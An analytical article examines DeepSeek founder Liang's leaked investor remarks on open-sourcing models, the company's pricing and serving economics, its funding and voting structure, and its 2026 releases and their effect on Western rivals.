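Another of Liang's remarks is more useful to anyone who depends on DeepSeek's downloads. In elsewhere's version, he said that the open models are the same ones DeepSeek deploys, and that it wouldn't release a slightly worse model while running a better one itself. The remark describes what the company already does, without a "may", and outsiders can partly check it. DeepSeek's record mostly supports it, except for the R1 preview of late 2024.

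This remark also changed in the retelling. Lin Sinan quoted Liang as saying that DeepSeek would not open-source "a bad" large model, which is a much weaker promise than not holding back a slightly better one. At TechNode, Li wrote that DeepSeek would use the same models "internally and externally", which goes further than the wording elsewhere. The Chinese verb, 部署, means "deploy", which here most naturally means running a model for customers. A company can keep that promise and still have a stronger model that it uses only for research, as DeepSeek briefly did with an early version of R1. Liang told the investors that he wanted the next generation of models to be useful to DeepSeek's own developers first and to everyone else second, so the gap between the models DeepSeek deploys and the models it has may come to matter more.

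He also compared DeepSeek with Zhipu, the open-model developer known abroad as Z.ai. In the transcript he says that Zhipu's openness feels forced, as if the company did not really want it, whereas DeepSeek is open because it wants to be. If he is right, Zhipu might close its models once nothing forced it to keep them open, and DeepSeek would not be tempted to. But he was describing a competitor's motives to his own investors, and he offered no evidence for them. The criticism does not appear in elsewhere's 52 remarks, which mention Zhipu only among the companies he would like to help. Huxiu's summary broadened it into a criticism of DeepSeek's peers in general.

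### What Liang did not promise

Even if the transcript is completely accurate, Liang committed DeepSeek to very little. He gave no date and set no limit on how long a model could be sold through the API before people could download it, so a delay of a year would be consistent with his words. He also didn't say whether "strongest" refers to the best model DeepSeek sells or the best it has, including unreleased ones.

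Liang did not name a licence, so DeepSeek could return to one that bans certain uses, like V2's, and still say it had done what he expected. He also did not offer to publish the training data, and nothing suggests that he meant anything more by "open source" than releasing the weights.

Above all, the remark is not binding. Liang was telling a closed meeting of investors what he expected, and the developers who build on DeepSeek's models were not there. DeepSeek has never acknowledged the remark, so they could hardly hold the company to it. Liang could also change his mind for reasons that did not come up in May, such as safety. Nobody raised the dangers of AGI in the four-hour meeting, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* points out, so the remark came with no safety conditions. DeepSeek added some in the written policy it published on 3 December. Under that policy, ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek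 Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported, approval to offer a model online no longer means approval to release its weights.

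## Liang's case for openness, and whether it holds

Liang made no firm promise about the strongest models, so how far to rely on his remark depends on the reasons behind it. In 2024 he called open source more a cultural matter than a commercial one. In May 2026, if the leaked transcript is accurate, he argued that it also made commercial sense, as long as DeepSeek didn't try to earn too much.

### The argument

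Liang's reasons are scattered over the four hours. Put in order, they go roughly like this:

1. AI may come to make up a tenth of GDP. No company can keep a market that size to itself, and one that tries will fail.
2. A company that passes up easy profits is more likely to reach AGI, which will be worth far more.
3. Openness helps to hold DeepSeek's staff together, and DeepSeek needs them to reach AGI.
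4. Closing the models would bring no clear benefit.
5. Few other companies can run the models as cheaply as DeepSeek, so publishing them costs it little business.

Liang knew that the first point sounded odd. In Huxiu's copy of the transcript, he says that an ordinary software company might have a market of a few billion dollars a year, and that open-sourcing the product could shrink this to a few hundred million or less. He thinks AI is different because even a small share of the market would be enormous. Later he describes a kind of auction in which a company that wants 5 per cent of the world's GDP loses to one that would accept 1 per cent, which loses to one that would accept 0.1 per cent. The bidding stops when the share is too small for a company to survive on. He expected OpenAI to run into this problem, partly because Chinese companies would settle for less.

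But this is an argument for low prices, and DeepSeek could have charged the same prices while keeping V4 closed. The link to openness is Liang's remark that a company needs some mechanism to limit its own gains. He doesn't say so, but open weights are a good example. Once anyone can host a model, DeepSeek can't charge much more for it than other hosts do, and it can't reverse the release. Customers then have to trust Liang's restraint only for the next model, which DeepSeek could still keep closed.

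Liang's prediction that greedy companies will lose has not come true so far. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Yicai. But Liang was talking about the long run, and may still be right.

### Six times the price of a server

In elsewhere's version, Liang said openness has no effect on DeepSeek's business provided that the company earns only a certain profit, but would hurt a company that wanted to earn a hundredfold. In the full transcript, the acceptable level is "six times". If a company charged a hundred times its costs, someone else could easily undercut it by hosting the same model and charging twenty times the cost.

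He linked the six to DeepSeek's pricing rule, which is that a server should earn back its purchase price in about ten months. (One investor typed on the screen that this was too much profit. Liang agreed that there was room to cut prices.) The transcript doesn't show how ten months becomes six times, but there is a simple way to get there:

income over the server's life ÷ purchase price = months in use ÷ months to earn back the price

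A server used for 60 months earns 60 ÷ 10 = 6 times its price, and one used for 36 months earns 3.6 times. Liang told the investors that Nvidia's chips could be written off over five years and Huawei's over three at most, so he may well have had the 60-month figure in mind, though this is an inference. He may instead have been thinking of an analysis of R1's API that DeepSeek published in February 2025. As ChinaTalk recounts, it showed income of $562,027 a day at a profit margin of 545 per cent. A profit of 545 per cent of costs means income of about 6.5 times costs. DeepSeek presented that income as theoretical, because many of the users it counted paid less than the full price or nothing.

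Either way, "six times" overstates the profit. The 60-month sum counts income, and subtracting the price of the server leaves five times that price. DeepSeek still has to pay for electricity, buildings, staff and research, including the cost of training the model, out of what remains. The calculation also assumes that the server is as busy in its fifth year as in its first and that prices never fall. If the server earned the full amount for 20 months and half as much for the next 40, its total income would be four times its price. Liang expected the multiple to drop to four or three eventually.

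### Why the model is hard to run

Liang's condition holds only if other companies can't host DeepSeek's models much more cheaply than DeepSeek can. He was confident they couldn't, saying that even if you tell people everything, running the model is difficult and running it cheaply is harder still. He guessed that Alibaba's or Tencent's costs would be several times DeepSeek's.

Memory is the first obstacle. V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has only 640, and it also needs memory for users' conversations. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would fill twenty such chips at one byte each, or ten at half a byte each. Newer chips hold more, so fewer are needed, but a host still needs several expensive ones working as a single machine. V4-Flash, at about 285 gigabytes, fits on four of the older chips.

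The other difficulty is keeping the chips busy. V4-Pro uses only about 3 per cent of its weights for any one token, but the next token may need a different 3 per cent, so all the weights have to stay in memory. Reading them takes time, so a host saves money by processing many customers' requests together and using each read for several of them. A host with few customers pays for the same chips and gets much less out of them. Even with many customers, it has to spread the work across the chips so that none are idle.

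DeepSeek has published tools for much of this. Liang said the principles are well known but few companies have both the ability and the will to apply them. He said a small start-up lacks the people, and a large company finds it hard to organise them. He called this the "sweet point" of a company DeepSeek's size. He said his only worry about other hosts was that they might run the models badly.

### What other companies charge

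Outsiders can't see the hosts' costs, but they can compare prices. Customers pay separately for input (the text they send) and output (the text the model writes).

In the spring and early summer of 2026, V4-Pro's prices supported Liang's case. DeepSeek launched the model at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, then offered a temporary 75% discount. It made the discount permanent on 22 May, according to *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Karo Zieminski, 2026). In the transcript, dated two days earlier, Liang says staff cheered when he cut a model's price to a quarter. The model's name appears there as "DDCP", which may be V4-Pro, wrongly transcribed by the software.

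No outside host came close to the new price. tokenmonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, an anonymous price tracker, compared what 15 sellers would charge a customer who sends 150 million tokens a month and receives 30 million. DeepSeek would have charged about $91. Baidu was next at $160, followed by StreamLake at $183. DeepInfra would have charged $273. The tracker would be weak evidence by itself, but its totals for DeepSeek and DeepInfra agree with prices reported elsewhere.

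Hosts could match DeepSeek's prices on V4-Flash, which fits easily on one server, but not on the model that doesn't fit so easily. SiliconFlow's *DeepSeek V4 API Pricing* lists V4-Flash at $0.13 for input and $0.28 for output, almost the same as DeepSeek's own $0.14 and $0.28. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* lists prices as low as $0.09 and $0.18, although Doubleword mainly sells a slower service for jobs that can wait.

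Then DeepSeek (2026) announced higher prices from 16 August. It stressed that off-peak use would cost half as much as peak use, but even the off-peak price of V4-Pro was 50% higher than the old price for input and more than double the old price for output. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens.

| Seller of V4-Pro | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, before 16 August 2026 | 0.435 | 0.87 |
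| SiliconFlow, before DeepSeek's rise | 1.60 | 3.135 |
| DeepSeek, off-peak, from 16 August | 0.66 | 1.98 |
| DeepSeek, peak, from 16 August | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| DeepInfra, November 2026 | 1.30 | 2.60 |
| GMI, November 2026 | 1.056 | 3.168 |
| DigitalOcean and Baseten, November 2026 | 1.32 | 3.96 |

DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* defines peak hours as seven hours each weekday, covering the morning and afternoon in China. During those hours, DeepSeek no longer has the lowest list price. The tracker's hypothetical customer would now pay DeepSeek about $158 off-peak or $317 at peak, compared with $273 at DeepInfra at any hour.

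DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Pricing (0813)* (2026), which is partly an advertisement, emphasizes DeepInfra's lower price for output but acknowledges that DeepSeek charges much less for repeated input. Programs that work through long tasks send the same text many times, so this discount helps explain the result in Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, an independent comparison of eight sellers by the cost of completing a test task. DeepSeek was the cheapest at $1.77, but Nebius charged $1.85 and Novita $1.86. These differences are much smaller than the gap of several times that Liang described.

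Five of the seven outside hosts in that comparison charge exactly $3.96 for output, the same as DeepSeek at peak. One of them, SiliconFlow, charged $3.135 before DeepSeek raised its price. SiliconFlow's costs are unlikely to have risen by a quarter in those few months, so it probably charged more because DeepSeek's increase allowed it to. DeepInfra also notes that on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, Alibaba and Baidu offer output slightly below even DeepSeek's off-peak price. They are the sort of large company that Liang thought would struggle. They may be selling at a loss, though, and prices are little guide to what a host earns.

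Liang said that at a ten-month payback, independent hosts would make no money from DeepSeek's models. This is believable for V4-Pro at the May price, but the August prices make it less so. If the May price meant a ten-month payback, the same customer on the same hardware would now pay back a server in less than six months off-peak and less than three at peak. DeepSeek may have raised prices because its costs rose and because it wants to move some traffic out of busy hours. But if the higher prices mean higher margins, DeepSeek has moved towards the kind of business that, by Liang's own account, openness hurts.

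### What DeepSeek gives up

Liang told the investors that DeepSeek could double its prices and people would use almost as many tokens, so its income would nearly double. At the time he was probably right. If V4-Pro had cost twice as much in early summer, only one of the tracker's fourteen outside hosts would have charged less. DeepSeek could therefore have earned much more while keeping its models open. In August it partly reversed its low pricing without closing any of its models.

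Openness itself costs DeepSeek money in other ways. It limits how much DeepSeek can charge, because customers can move to another host. Companies that run the models on their own machines pay DeepSeek nothing, as ChinaTalk points out, and after R1 many Chinese businesses and government bodies connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems. Nobody knows how many of them would have paid for a closed model. Some presumably chose DeepSeek because they could run it privately.

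Liang thought API sales could reach several hundred million dollars a year, and that about $1 billion would cover research and all the company's other costs. DeepSeek's theoretical income in February 2025 was equivalent to about $205 million a year. Under the ten-month rule, a server earns 1.2 times its price each year, so $1 billion of income requires about $830 million worth of servers. Those servers would all have to be reasonably busy serving customers, and would be unavailable for research.

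That looks achievable, but "all costs" can't include the chips Liang wanted to buy. He told the investors that he would ideally spend the entire first funding round on chips within six months. The round came to about 51 billion yuan, more than seven times the $1 billion. API income might keep DeepSeek running at its present size, but it wouldn't pay for the much larger models he hoped to train.

Liang's claim that closing brings no clear benefit also depends on how good DeepSeek's models are. He asked what ByteDance had gained by keeping its model closed, and said he couldn't see anything. But in May 2026 DeepSeek was behind the American leaders, and few customers will pay a large premium for a model that isn't the best. If DeepSeek had the best model, they might pay many times what it costs to run, and by Liang's own reasoning openness would then be expensive. Keeping a model closed would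 also stop competitors from using DeepSeek's work in their research, and let the company block dangerous uses, which he did not discuss.

However, Liang expected DeepSeek's next big model to use around 150 billion weights for each token, three times as many as V4-Pro. Fewer companies would be able to host it, so DeepSeek would lose less business by publishing it, but it would also be less useful to the people who downloaded it.

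### Staff, chips and AGI

Liang said the one thing he could not compromise on was keeping the team together. He argued that DeepSeek has no formal management system and relies instead on a shared vision, which "itself requires open source". Giving the models away makes employees proud of their work and so less likely to leave.

Several important people left anyway. China Newsweek lists Guo Daya, a core contributor to V3 and R1, who went to ByteDance, and Wang Bingxuan, a main author of DeepSeek's first language model, who went to Tencent. Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli, reportedly for about ten million yuan a year. The magazine reports that many people in the industry doubt DeepSeek raised outside money because it was short of cash, and outside observers guess that the real pressure was the risk of losing staff. Employees held share options, but nobody could say what these were worth in a company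 with no outside investors and no plan to list. Liang's remarks to the investors support this guess. He said the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of people leaving, because employees now had valuable options.

So openness wasn't enough to keep everyone. It may still help, and Liang said DeepSeek loses fewer people than its competitors do. But its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else he offers, such as letting researchers spend half their working time on whatever interests them. A former intern told China Newsweek that the attraction was the chance to build a large model from scratch. In Liang's story, the staff cheered a price cut, which a closed company could also have made.

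Liang's broader claim is that restraint makes AGI more likely. Besides open weights, this restraint includes not fighting to keep the many users who joined after R1, not making video generators, and trying not to become any internet company's enemy. In elsewhere's account, he says that having no enemies makes DeepSeek's own environment easier. He may be partly right, since Tencent, which has its own AI models, became DeepSeek's largest outside investor.

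But Liang also blames the whole gap with the United States on resources, chiefly computing power. He estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take some 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 older Nvidia chips. A company that needs chips so badly seems foolish to turn down income.

Liang answered that DeepSeek couldn't find enough chips to buy, even with the money. He said his purchasing department would have done extremely well if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026. That is a good answer for now, because extra profit would mostly have sat in the bank, but it will get weaker. Liang expected China's shortage of chip production to last through about 2028 and doubted that it would still exist in five years. Once DeepSeek can buy as many chips as it can afford, any profit it passes up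 will mean less computing power.

### The investors, and who can overrule Liang

DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June 2026. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that Liang himself put in a controlling share, nearly two fifths of the money. At the end of October, the press reported the sums for the second, larger round, and in November new entries in China's company register showed who the backers were. DeepSeek had not commented on the sums when Yicai reported them and the backers on 19 November.

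| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Estimated value of DeepSeek afterwards | 325 to 351 billion yuan (around $50 billion) | About 615.5 billion yuan (around $90 billion) |
| Liang | About 20 billion yuan | None reported |
| Tencent | About 10 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
| CATL, the battery maker | About 5 billion yuan | About 10 billion yuan |
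| Votes for outside investors | None, with one probable exception | None |

Yicai had reported in July that the other investors in the first round included NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital, which each put in about 3 billion yuan. A national AI investment fund put in just under 1 billion. The second round had 31 backers, including China Mobile, China Telecom, the phone maker Vivo and the social media company Xiaohongshu. State-owned investors supplied 27 per cent of the money. DeepSeek had first aimed to raise 50 billion yuan but increased the target twice because so many investors wanted to join.

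DeepSeek's investors accepted unusual terms. In the second round, their money went into a partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which owns about 17 per cent of DeepSeek. Guo Wenqing (郭文青, 2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that these backers have no voting rights. Liang owns 99 per cent of Hangzhou Chengce, the company that manages the partnership but holds only 0.0001 per cent of it. The first round worked the same way, except that the national AI fund invested outside Liang's partnership. Its stake is only about 0.3 per cent, so any votes it has hardly matter. First-round investors also can't sell their shares for five years, according to China Newsweek. IT Home puts Liang's direct and indirect holding at about 67 per cent after both rounds.

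Outside shareholders therefore can't force DeepSeek to close its models. Investors who disliked the arrangement could only decline to invest. One who took part in the first-round talks and declined told Yicai that DeepSeek was among the best in the world but had not said enough about how it would make money or how investors would get their money back.

Those who did invest still expect a return. At 615.5 billion yuan, DeepSeek is worth roughly ninety times the $1 billion of yearly revenue at which Liang hoped to break even. This doesn't contradict his case for limited profit, because his limit applies to the margin on each server, not to total profit. If AI does grow to a tenth of GDP, even 0.1 per cent of world GDP would be more than $100 billion a year. But the investors are betting on that growth, and on DeepSeek having enough chips to serve its share. If growth disappoints, the quickest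 way to raise profits is to raise margins, and open weights limit how far DeepSeek can do that.

A stock market listing would add to the pressure. DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, in September. Yicai cites market reports that DeepSeek has asked CITIC Securities, one of its new investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027. Guo says a source confirmed CITIC's role. When an investor asked in May how DeepSeek would balance research against public shareholders, Liang said it could manage both. In the worst case, he said, API sales alone could support a listed company.

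Liang's majority would protect him from public shareholders too, but not from his own employees' interest in the share price. He gave them options to keep them at the company, and the options lose value if investors decide that an open DeepSeek can't earn enough. Keeping the team together, his main reason for openness, could then become a reason to close the best models.

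## July to December 2026: DeepSeek's next releases and the pressure on Western rivals

DeepSeek has kept its models open so far, though Liang's reasons for openness may weaken as the company grows. Between the leak in July and early December, it released final versions of both V4 models and then a new model to replace them, publishing the weights of each within about a day of its release. It is less clear that this hurt Western companies, as some July headlines predicted it would. Prices fell sharply at the cheap end of the market, but customers kept paying a great deal for the best closed models.

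### What DeepSeek released

The final V4-Flash came out on 31 July, just over a week after the leak. It has the same design and size as the April preview, but DeepSeek trained it further for agent work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself using software tools. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, it solved 82.7 per cent of the problems, against 61.8 per cent for the preview. DeepSeek released the weights on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, according to Open Source For You's *DeepSeek Open Sources Production DeepSeek-V4-Flash Under MIT Licence*.

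The final V4-Pro followed in August. On the 12th, Willison (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* that the model was available only through an API. He couldn't confirm whether DeepSeek would release the weights, but thought it likely. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) dates their release to 13 August, again under the MIT licence. Willison writes from California, where the date is behind China's for much of the day, so the weights may have followed the API by only a few hours.

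V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September after two days of limited testing, mattered more. It has 552 billion weights, about a third as many as V4-Pro, and accepts images as well as text. It uses 8 billion weights for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which saves computation because long tasks involve far more reading than writing. It also needs only a quarter as much fast memory as the previous generation to store intermediate results.

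DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on performance, cost and speed. It said it would answer all V4-Pro requests with V4.1-Flash from 14 September until V4.1-Pro was ready. The smaller model therefore became the strongest DeepSeek offered. Carl Franzen (2026) of VentureBeat confirmed that its weights were on Hugging Face under the MIT licence.

DeepSeek was withdrawing V4-Pro, its flagship, a month after finishing it, but other companies were still selling it in November because the model could be downloaded. If it had been closed, a business that had tuned its software to V4-Pro would have had to start again with another model.

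| Release | Weights published? | Licence | Anything stronger on the API alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, final version, 31 July | Yes, the same day | MIT | No |
| V4-Pro, final version, 13 August | Yes, within about a day | MIT | No |
| V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, 21 August | Unclear | Unclear | An experimental model, withdrawn on 10 September |
| V4.1-Flash, 10 September | Yes, at launch | MIT | No |
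| V4.1-Flash update, 17 October | Yes | Presumably MIT, DeepSeek's usual practice | Possibly, in November |
| Code for Huawei's Ascend chips, 1 December | Not a model | Apache 2.0 | Not applicable |

The "possibly" refers to V4.1-Pro. On 8 November the Chinese technology site 快科技 (Kuai Keji) reported that DeepSeek was quietly testing it on customers who requested V4-Pro. The main evidence was a software developer's private set of 50 tasks. The model then served as V4-Pro completed 32 of them three times in a row, compared with 24 for the August version. But DeepSeek had said in September that it would answer those requests with V4.1-Flash, so the developer may have tested that model instead. If the report was right, some customers were briefly using a model that nobody could download, much as they had with the R1 preview in 2024.

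The site expected V4.1-Pro within a week. The model does not appear in DeepSeek's list of releases, whose latest entry is dated 13 November, and the performance figures the company published in December were still for V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek has kept its strongest confirmed model open since the leak, but it has not yet had to decide whether to do the same with the larger V4.1-Pro.

The entry for 13 November is a set of ready-made services for app developers, including web search, file reading and speech recognition, which DeepSeek sells through its API. Someone who downloads a model has to build or buy the equivalents, so the weights may become a smaller part of what DeepSeek's paying customers use.

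### The code for Huawei's chips

DeepSeek also open-sourced more of the software that runs its models. TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reported that on 20 October the company published DeepInfer, the system behind its own service, which works on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. It came with a smaller program that converts text into tokens and back exactly as DeepSeek's API does. Mistakes in this step can make a good model look bad, which was Liang's one worry about other hosts. Phoenix's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer* (凤凰网, 2026) added that DeepSeek would publish the code for its future models in the same place.

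On 1 December, DeepSeek released the version of DeepInfer that serves V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that the licence is Apache 2.0, which is about as permissive as MIT and also grants rights to any patents involved. DeepSeek published figures from two hours of real traffic that day. Users sent about 98,000 tokens per request on average, typically waited 277 milliseconds for the answer to begin, and then received about 138 tokens a second. At off-peak prices, each chip brought in about 118 yuan an hour.

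In the leaked transcript, Liang was confident that other companies couldn't run the models as cheaply even if DeepSeek disclosed everything about how it runs them. DeepSeek has now disclosed nearly all of this for two makes of chip.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describe a trade in which DeepSeek has models but can't buy enough computing power, while Huawei has chips but no leading AI laboratory to prove what they can do. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. Good free software makes Huawei's Ascend chips useful to more customers, who may eventually help pay for the chips DeepSeek needs. Nvidia is the Western company with the most to lose from this, but the loss may come slowly, because while China is short of chips, Huawei can probably sell all it makes even without better software.

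### How far behind the open models are

The gap between open and closed models is usually given in months, counted from when a closed model first matched the open model's score. The online chart *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this with scores from Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests into one index.

In April DeepSeek had the best open model, V4-Pro, which the chart puts level with an Anthropic model 2.2 months older. That was the smallest gap on the chart up to then. The largest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar estimate in January 2025, when he wrote that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. By June the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind.

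DeepSeek reported better results from its own tests. It said V4.1-Flash beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at several kinds of programming and office automation, and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on some tests (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). But the model trailed those two American models on graduate-level science questions (Liu Xiaojie 刘晓洁, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, 2026). Both American companies have since released stronger models. Franzen thought the early outside evidence pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence.

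Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group with its own capability index, found that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. It compares the gap in scores to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which is a noticeable step.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, gives the widest estimate. It found that open models were roughly four to six months behind closed ones on the nine tests with public questions, and eight to ten months behind on the eight with secret questions. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers can prepare for them, or because the questions can end up in the training data by accident. In the comments under the original post, a reader calculated from one set of results that V4-Pro was five to nine months behind, depending on which closed models it was compared with, and was told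 that this sounded right.

Three months is therefore best treated as a low estimate of the gap. Open models may be nearly as good as the best models for work that resembles the well-known tests, but they are probably more than half a year behind on unfamiliar work.

### Prices

On 30 July, the day before the final V4-Flash appeared, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent. It also cut the price of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The table shows what Luna and DeepSeek's small models would cost the earlier hypothetical customer, who sends 150 million tokens a month and receives 30 million. Prices are in dollars per million tokens.

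| Model | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | 1.00 | 6.00 | $330 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | $66 |
| V4-Flash, 31 July | 0.14 | 0.27 | $29 |
| V4.1-Flash, off-peak, from 10 September | 0.15 | 0.60 | $41 |
| V4.1-Flash, peak, from 10 September | 0.30 | 1.20 | $81 |

OpenAI's Luna went from costing eleven times as much as V4-Flash to a little more than twice as much. By September it cost less than V4.1-Flash at peak hours. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI was responding to DeepSeek, because V4-Flash had been almost as cheap since April and several other companies were also cutting prices that month. OpenAI may also have found a cheaper way to run its model. But without cheap competitors, it would have had little reason to pass on so much of the saving.

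These bills leave out the discount for repeated input, which matters a great deal for agents. V4.1-Flash charges only $0.003 per million tokens for text it has recently processed, at off-peak times. In the December figures, which 凤凰网 also reported, 97.2 per cent of the input was of this kind. For an average request of 98,440 tokens, the input therefore costs:

95,684 × $0.003 ÷ 1,000,000 + 2,756 × $0.15 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.0007

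Without the discount it would cost about $0.015, or 21 times as much.

The cost of a task depends on how much a model writes as well as its price per token, and some models write much more than others to reach an answer. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported DeepSeek's claim that its October update to V4.1-Flash finished tasks faster and with shorter outputs. Shorter outputs lower the cost of a task even if the price per token stays the same. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, suggested that the final V4-Flash might be the best value of any model, based on its position on Artificial Analysis' chart of cost per task against ability.

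The switch to V4.1-Flash also undid much of DeepSeek's August price increase. If the company kept to its plan, its own customers paid the higher V4-Pro rates for only four weeks. The hypothetical customer's off-peak bill would then have fallen from $158 to $41, for a model that DeepSeek considers better. The lower price fits Liang's talk of limited profit better than the August prices did.

### What the weekly usage figures count

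Nearly every Monday in the autumn of 2026, Yicai reported that Chinese models led the world in use. On 23 November, it reported in a headline that DeepSeek was first for a fifth week. A week later, it reported that weekly use of Chinese models was nine times that of foreign ones and that Chinese models had led for 31 weeks in a row. By that count, their lead began at the end of April, within days of V4's release.

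Figures of this kind appear to come from OpenRouter, which publishes how many tokens it passes on to each model. It is one of the few sources that show outsiders which models customers choose, but its figures exclude people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, buy through a large cloud company, or use a chatbot app. They also exclude people who run downloaded models on their own machines, so in that respect they undercount open models.

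The comparison between countries can be narrower still, covering only part of the traffic. An anonymous web page about V4, which is a weak source, gives figures for one week in spring 2026, when OpenRouter handled about 27 trillion tokens. Chinese models accounted for 12.96 trillion and American ones for 3.03 trillion. The Chinese share was therefore 81 per cent of the two countries' combined total, but 48 per cent of all traffic. The other 11 trillion tokens presumably went to models too far down the rankings for anyone to have sorted them by country.

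Token volume is also a poor guide to revenue. With DeepSeek's discount and the share of repeated text it reported in December, a trillion tokens of input to V4.1-Flash would bring in only about $7,000 off-peak, plus whatever the output earned. If OpenRouter's customers had paid an average of $5 per million tokens in that spring week, far more than DeepSeek charges for anything, the whole 27 trillion would have come to $135 million. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion averaged about $1.3 billion a week.

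The weekly stories are good evidence that developers who shop around send a lot of work to Chinese models, and that DeepSeek has been a favourite since its October update, but not that Chinese companies have most of the market. Yicai seems aware of this, since its 23 November subheading said that Chinese models still had to find a way to make money.

### What other companies release

DeepSeek's Western rivals would still face competition from free models if DeepSeek closed its best ones. Moonshot published Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July. Z.ai also publishes strong models, though Liang thinks it does so reluctantly. Customers who chose DeepSeek for its open weights could switch to either company, which gives DeepSeek a practical reason to stay open that Liang didn't mention.

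Larger Chinese companies are more selective about which models they publish. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest of 2025, on its own servers. ByteDance sells its main models as a closed service. In August 2025 it published a much smaller model with 36 billion weights.

In the United States, OpenAI has moved partway towards openness. Days after R1 appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed, that it was not their highest priority, and that OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in previous years. In August 2025 the company published two open-weight models, both weaker than the ones it was selling.

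Meta has moved away from open models. It did more than any other American company to spread them with its Llama family, but in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Muse Spark, the first model in its next family, came out in April 2026 without open weights. Even so, by October there were enough new American open models for Brand and Lambert (2026) to announce in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that Western open models were striking back.

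Most leading AI companies keep their best models closed, and most companies that publish theirs are some way behind. A company that is behind loses little by publishing its model, and gains users and attention. This incentive explains DeepSeek's behaviour about as well as Liang's explanation does. The two explanations would predict different behaviour only if DeepSeek took the lead.

### Whether free models hurt Western companies

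The best argument that DeepSeek's releases put pressure on Western rivals is that once a free model can handle a task, anyone with the hardware can offer to do it, so the price falls towards the cost of running the model. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely in his newsletter Interconnects, expects them to take a growing share of repetitive, automated work, including in new AI applications and businesses' back-office systems. Companies run these jobs millions of times, so small savings add up, and they don't need a more capable model once the work comes out right.

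Even companies with their own models may prefer a free one. Tencent added V4.1-Flash to its programming assistant, CodeBuddy, on the day the model was released. Liu Xiaojie quotes Tencent's AI team as saying that it had its own models, but that open source had always beaten private. Tencent is also DeepSeek's largest outside investor, so its praise is weaker evidence than its decision to use the model.

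But many customers want the best model and will pay for it. Lambert, who is one of them, argues in Interconnects that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up on the previous tasks. A law firm or a drug company doesn't save much by using a cheaper model if the work has to be done again. Lambert also thinks companies with closed models may pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users. DeepSeek can do this with its own customers, but it gets no feedback from people who run its models privately.

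Reliability and trust favour the closed companies too. DeepSeek's service broke down twice in one week in early November, according to 快科技. Some customers can't use DeepSeek at all. Brand and Lambert report that in October the US Department of Homeland Security restricted both the company and its models in civilian federal procurement, so downloading a model instead of using the API doesn't avoid the restriction.

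The financial evidence supports the second argument, and the first explains the price cuts. The two arguments apply to different products. A closed company with the best model can charge a high price for it until a free model does the same work, which takes about three to ten months by the estimates above. The company has to earn back most of the cost of training in that time. The most exposed models are the cheaper versions that OpenAI and others sell for routine work, and everything from companies that have never had the best model. Several of those companies are Chinese. DeepSeek's price cut in 2024 hit Alibaba and Baidu first, and V4.1-Flash competes most directly with Kimi and GLM.

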